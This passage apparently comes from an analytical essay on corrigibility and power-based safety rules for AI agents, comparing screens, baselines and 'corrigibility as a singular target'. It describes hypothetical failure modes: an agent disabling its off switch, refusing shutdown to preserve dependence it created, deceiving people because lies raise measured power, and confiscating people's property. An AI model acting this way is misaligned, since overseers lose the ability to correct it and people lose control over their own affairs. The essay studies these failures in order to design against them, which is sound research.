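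The last fix compares each outcome with a world in which the agent is off. Obeying then causes no loss of human power. But the rule now lets the agent take back everything its help has added, so the same contract passes. Disabling the switch passes too, because the manager still has seven goals, compared with four in the baseline.

| Rule, with a pass mark of 0.5 bits | Obey a shutdown order | Disable the off switch | Sign the contract |
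|---|---|---|---|
| Screen with no repair | Block | Pass | Block |
| Shutdown exempt | Pass | Pass | Block |
| "Off" has a weight of 7 | Pass | Block | Pass |
| Baseline with the agent off | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Shutdown exempt, off switch checked separately | Pass | Block | Block |

The last row combines the exemption with a second check, which discards any action that makes a shutdown order less likely to work. Nayebi's ranking of objectives also has a separate term for access to the off switch. The combination in the last row gives the right answer in all three cases, but the second check still depends on the world model. A model that leaves out who holds a password could also leave out who controls the switch.

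The baseline without the agent has a further weakness if people come to depend on the agent. Suppose the purchasing staff forget how to place orders, and the manager would now have only 0.5 bits if the agent stopped. If the baseline is a world where the agent stops today, it is allowed to take nearly everything she has. If the baseline is a world where the agent never existed, she would still have 2 bits there, so shutting down counts as a loss of 1.5 bits and the agent would refuse to stop because of the dependence it had created.

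### False beliefs that raise measured power

A working off switch is useless if the manager never learns that she should press it. If the agent falsely reports that all is well, she could still switch it off if she wanted to, so her capability for that goal stays the same and neither check screens out the false report.

Lies can even raise measured power. In an example from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, two people each have one goal and can cooperate or defect. The table shows a person's chance of reaching her goal.

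| Her choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 75% | 33% |
| Defect | 100% | 17% |

Each does best by doing the opposite of what she expects from the other. If their expectations are correct, one cooperates and has a 33% chance, while the other defects and has a 100% chance. If the robot convinces both that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a 75% chance. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, this raises their combined power by 1.5 bits, so a robot that maximises power has a reason to deceive them both.

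A screen gives the agent no reason to lie, but a screen on total power would allow the lie. Separate screens for each person would block it, because the chance of the person who would have defected falls from 100% to 75%, a loss of 0.83 bits. That is the wrong reason to block a lie. If both people already hold the false beliefs and one asks what the other will do, a truthful answer leads her to defect and cuts the other's chance from 75% to 33%. He loses 2.3 bits and the total falls by 1.5 bits, so either kind of screen would forbid the truthful answer.

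Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about one another and what the agent's model predicts. A simpler rule for an agent with a screen would discard any statement that is false according to its world model, but let the agent decline to answer. This would stop the false report to the manager, but the agent could still mislead her by choosing which truths to mention. Designers would probably also want to require the agent to answer questions about itself fully, because people need those answers to decide whether to switch it off.

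### Accepting correction as the only aim

Exemptions, second checks and honesty rules are all fixes added to an agent that has some other goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose removing that other goal. Their agent's one overriding objective is to empower a designated *principal* (the person or group in charge) to guide, correct and control it. It keeps itself running only because the principal may need it, and a shutdown order immediately overrides that reason. It also volunteers information about its own flaws and asks for advice before doing anything ambiguous or irreversible. Ram Potham is also a co-author of Heitzig's approach.

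Their examples show how strict the idea is. An agent told to throw out everything in the pantry fails if it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank, because it is pursuing something besides the principal's control. An agent told to draw cats should draw them, even though cat pictures don't affect anyone's power to correct it. Orders are one way the principal corrects the agent, and refusing even one would weaken that power.

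The best argument for this view is that any other goal gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown. The purchasing agent's evaluation stage will favour any action that passes the screen and keeps the agent running, so designers have to anticipate all such actions. An agent with no other goal has no reason to search for them. Potham and Harms also hope that a nearly corrigible agent would help its principal find and fix its remaining faults, so that small errors in training shrink over time.

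That hope is untested. Their paper is a research agenda without results, and one of its tasks is to design a formal measure of corrigibility. Harms told Wilbin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed from the proposal. Jeremy Gillen, who debated Harms in *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, doubts that aiming for corrigibility alone would make a superintelligent system behave better on an early attempt.

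The best argument for a screen is that it protects people from the principal as well as from the agent. Potham and Harms give the example of an agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. They class the refusal as a failure because the agent puts something else ahead of its principal's control. An agent that always put that control first would be only as safe as the person giving it orders. They recognise this danger and call for certified principals, audits, and technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal orders. A screen against actions that reduce other people's power could be one of those limits, so the two proposals differ less than they seem to.

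It may also be possible to keep an ordinary goal and remove the agent's reason to resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) has the agent score each action by the reward it would expect if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, so actually preventing them adds nothing to the score. The agent also considers one decision at a time, so it doesn't give up reward now to protect its goal later. Hudson reports that the method works for nearly any goal without sacrificing performance, and that it produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models given the method as a prompt. Prompting is a weak test of how an agent trained on such a goal would behave. If the method holds up in training, it would counter the claim that correction must be the agent's only aim, and it would suit the stage where an agent with a screen evaluates the remaining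 actions.

The case for deferring seems much stronger than the case for screening when the order is to stop. Suppose that if the agent wrongly obeys, the manager loses 1 bit for a day, until she restarts it, and that if it wrongly refuses, a faulty agent takes all 3 of her bits for a thousand days. Obeying is then better if there is more than about 1 chance in 3,000 that she has a good reason. The agent can still screen orders to act, because they can harm people who didn't give them. An order to delete the agent permanently falls in between, and it seems reasonable for the agent to ask for confirmation once before obeying.

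### Taking power away and letting it go

People often lose power for reasons other than the agent's actions, and the agent could step in. In one example from *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, someone has left a refrigerator open. The agent closes the door and tells the principal, because she can easily warm the food later if she wanted the door open, whereas food that spoils because the door was left open by mistake can't be recovered. A screen that compares actions with doing nothing would also allow the agent to close the door, but it would allow the agent to let the food spoil too.

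An agent that maximises human power must intervene in many more situations. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives the example of a pill that would put a person with 100 attainable goals into a permanent coma. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent lets her have the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million per step. Otherwise it withholds the pill, or takes it away if she already has it. Few people would object to this, but the same reasoning applies to motorcycles and mountain climbing whenever the agent judges the risk to be high enough.

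A screen leaves these decisions mostly to her. If she already has the pill, the agent may leave it with her. It may also confiscate the pill, because losing one goal in 101 reduces her power by only 0.014 bits. Designers who object to confiscation would need to add a rule. If she doesn't have the pill, a screen with a 5% limit on the probability of a large loss would let the agent give it to her only if the chance that she would ever take it was below 5%.

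If the baseline is the starting state, a rule against taking power becomes a duty to prevent people from losing it. People are always losing power somewhere, so this duty has no natural limit. Unlike a rule that only forbids taking power, it would give an agent grounds to watch everyone and gather the means to intervene.

That rule can still be too weak. An agent that sees the manager about to sign away her budget by mistake should at least tell her. Designers could require the agent to warn people about large losses it predicts and leave the decision to them. A warning can be wrong, and too many will teach people to ignore them, but warning people doesn't require the agent to override anyone. An agent that has already taken on a job, such as heating a house in a frost, needs a stronger duty. The resident has stopped making other arrangements because she relies on the agent, so if it stops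 of its own accord, it causes the loss.
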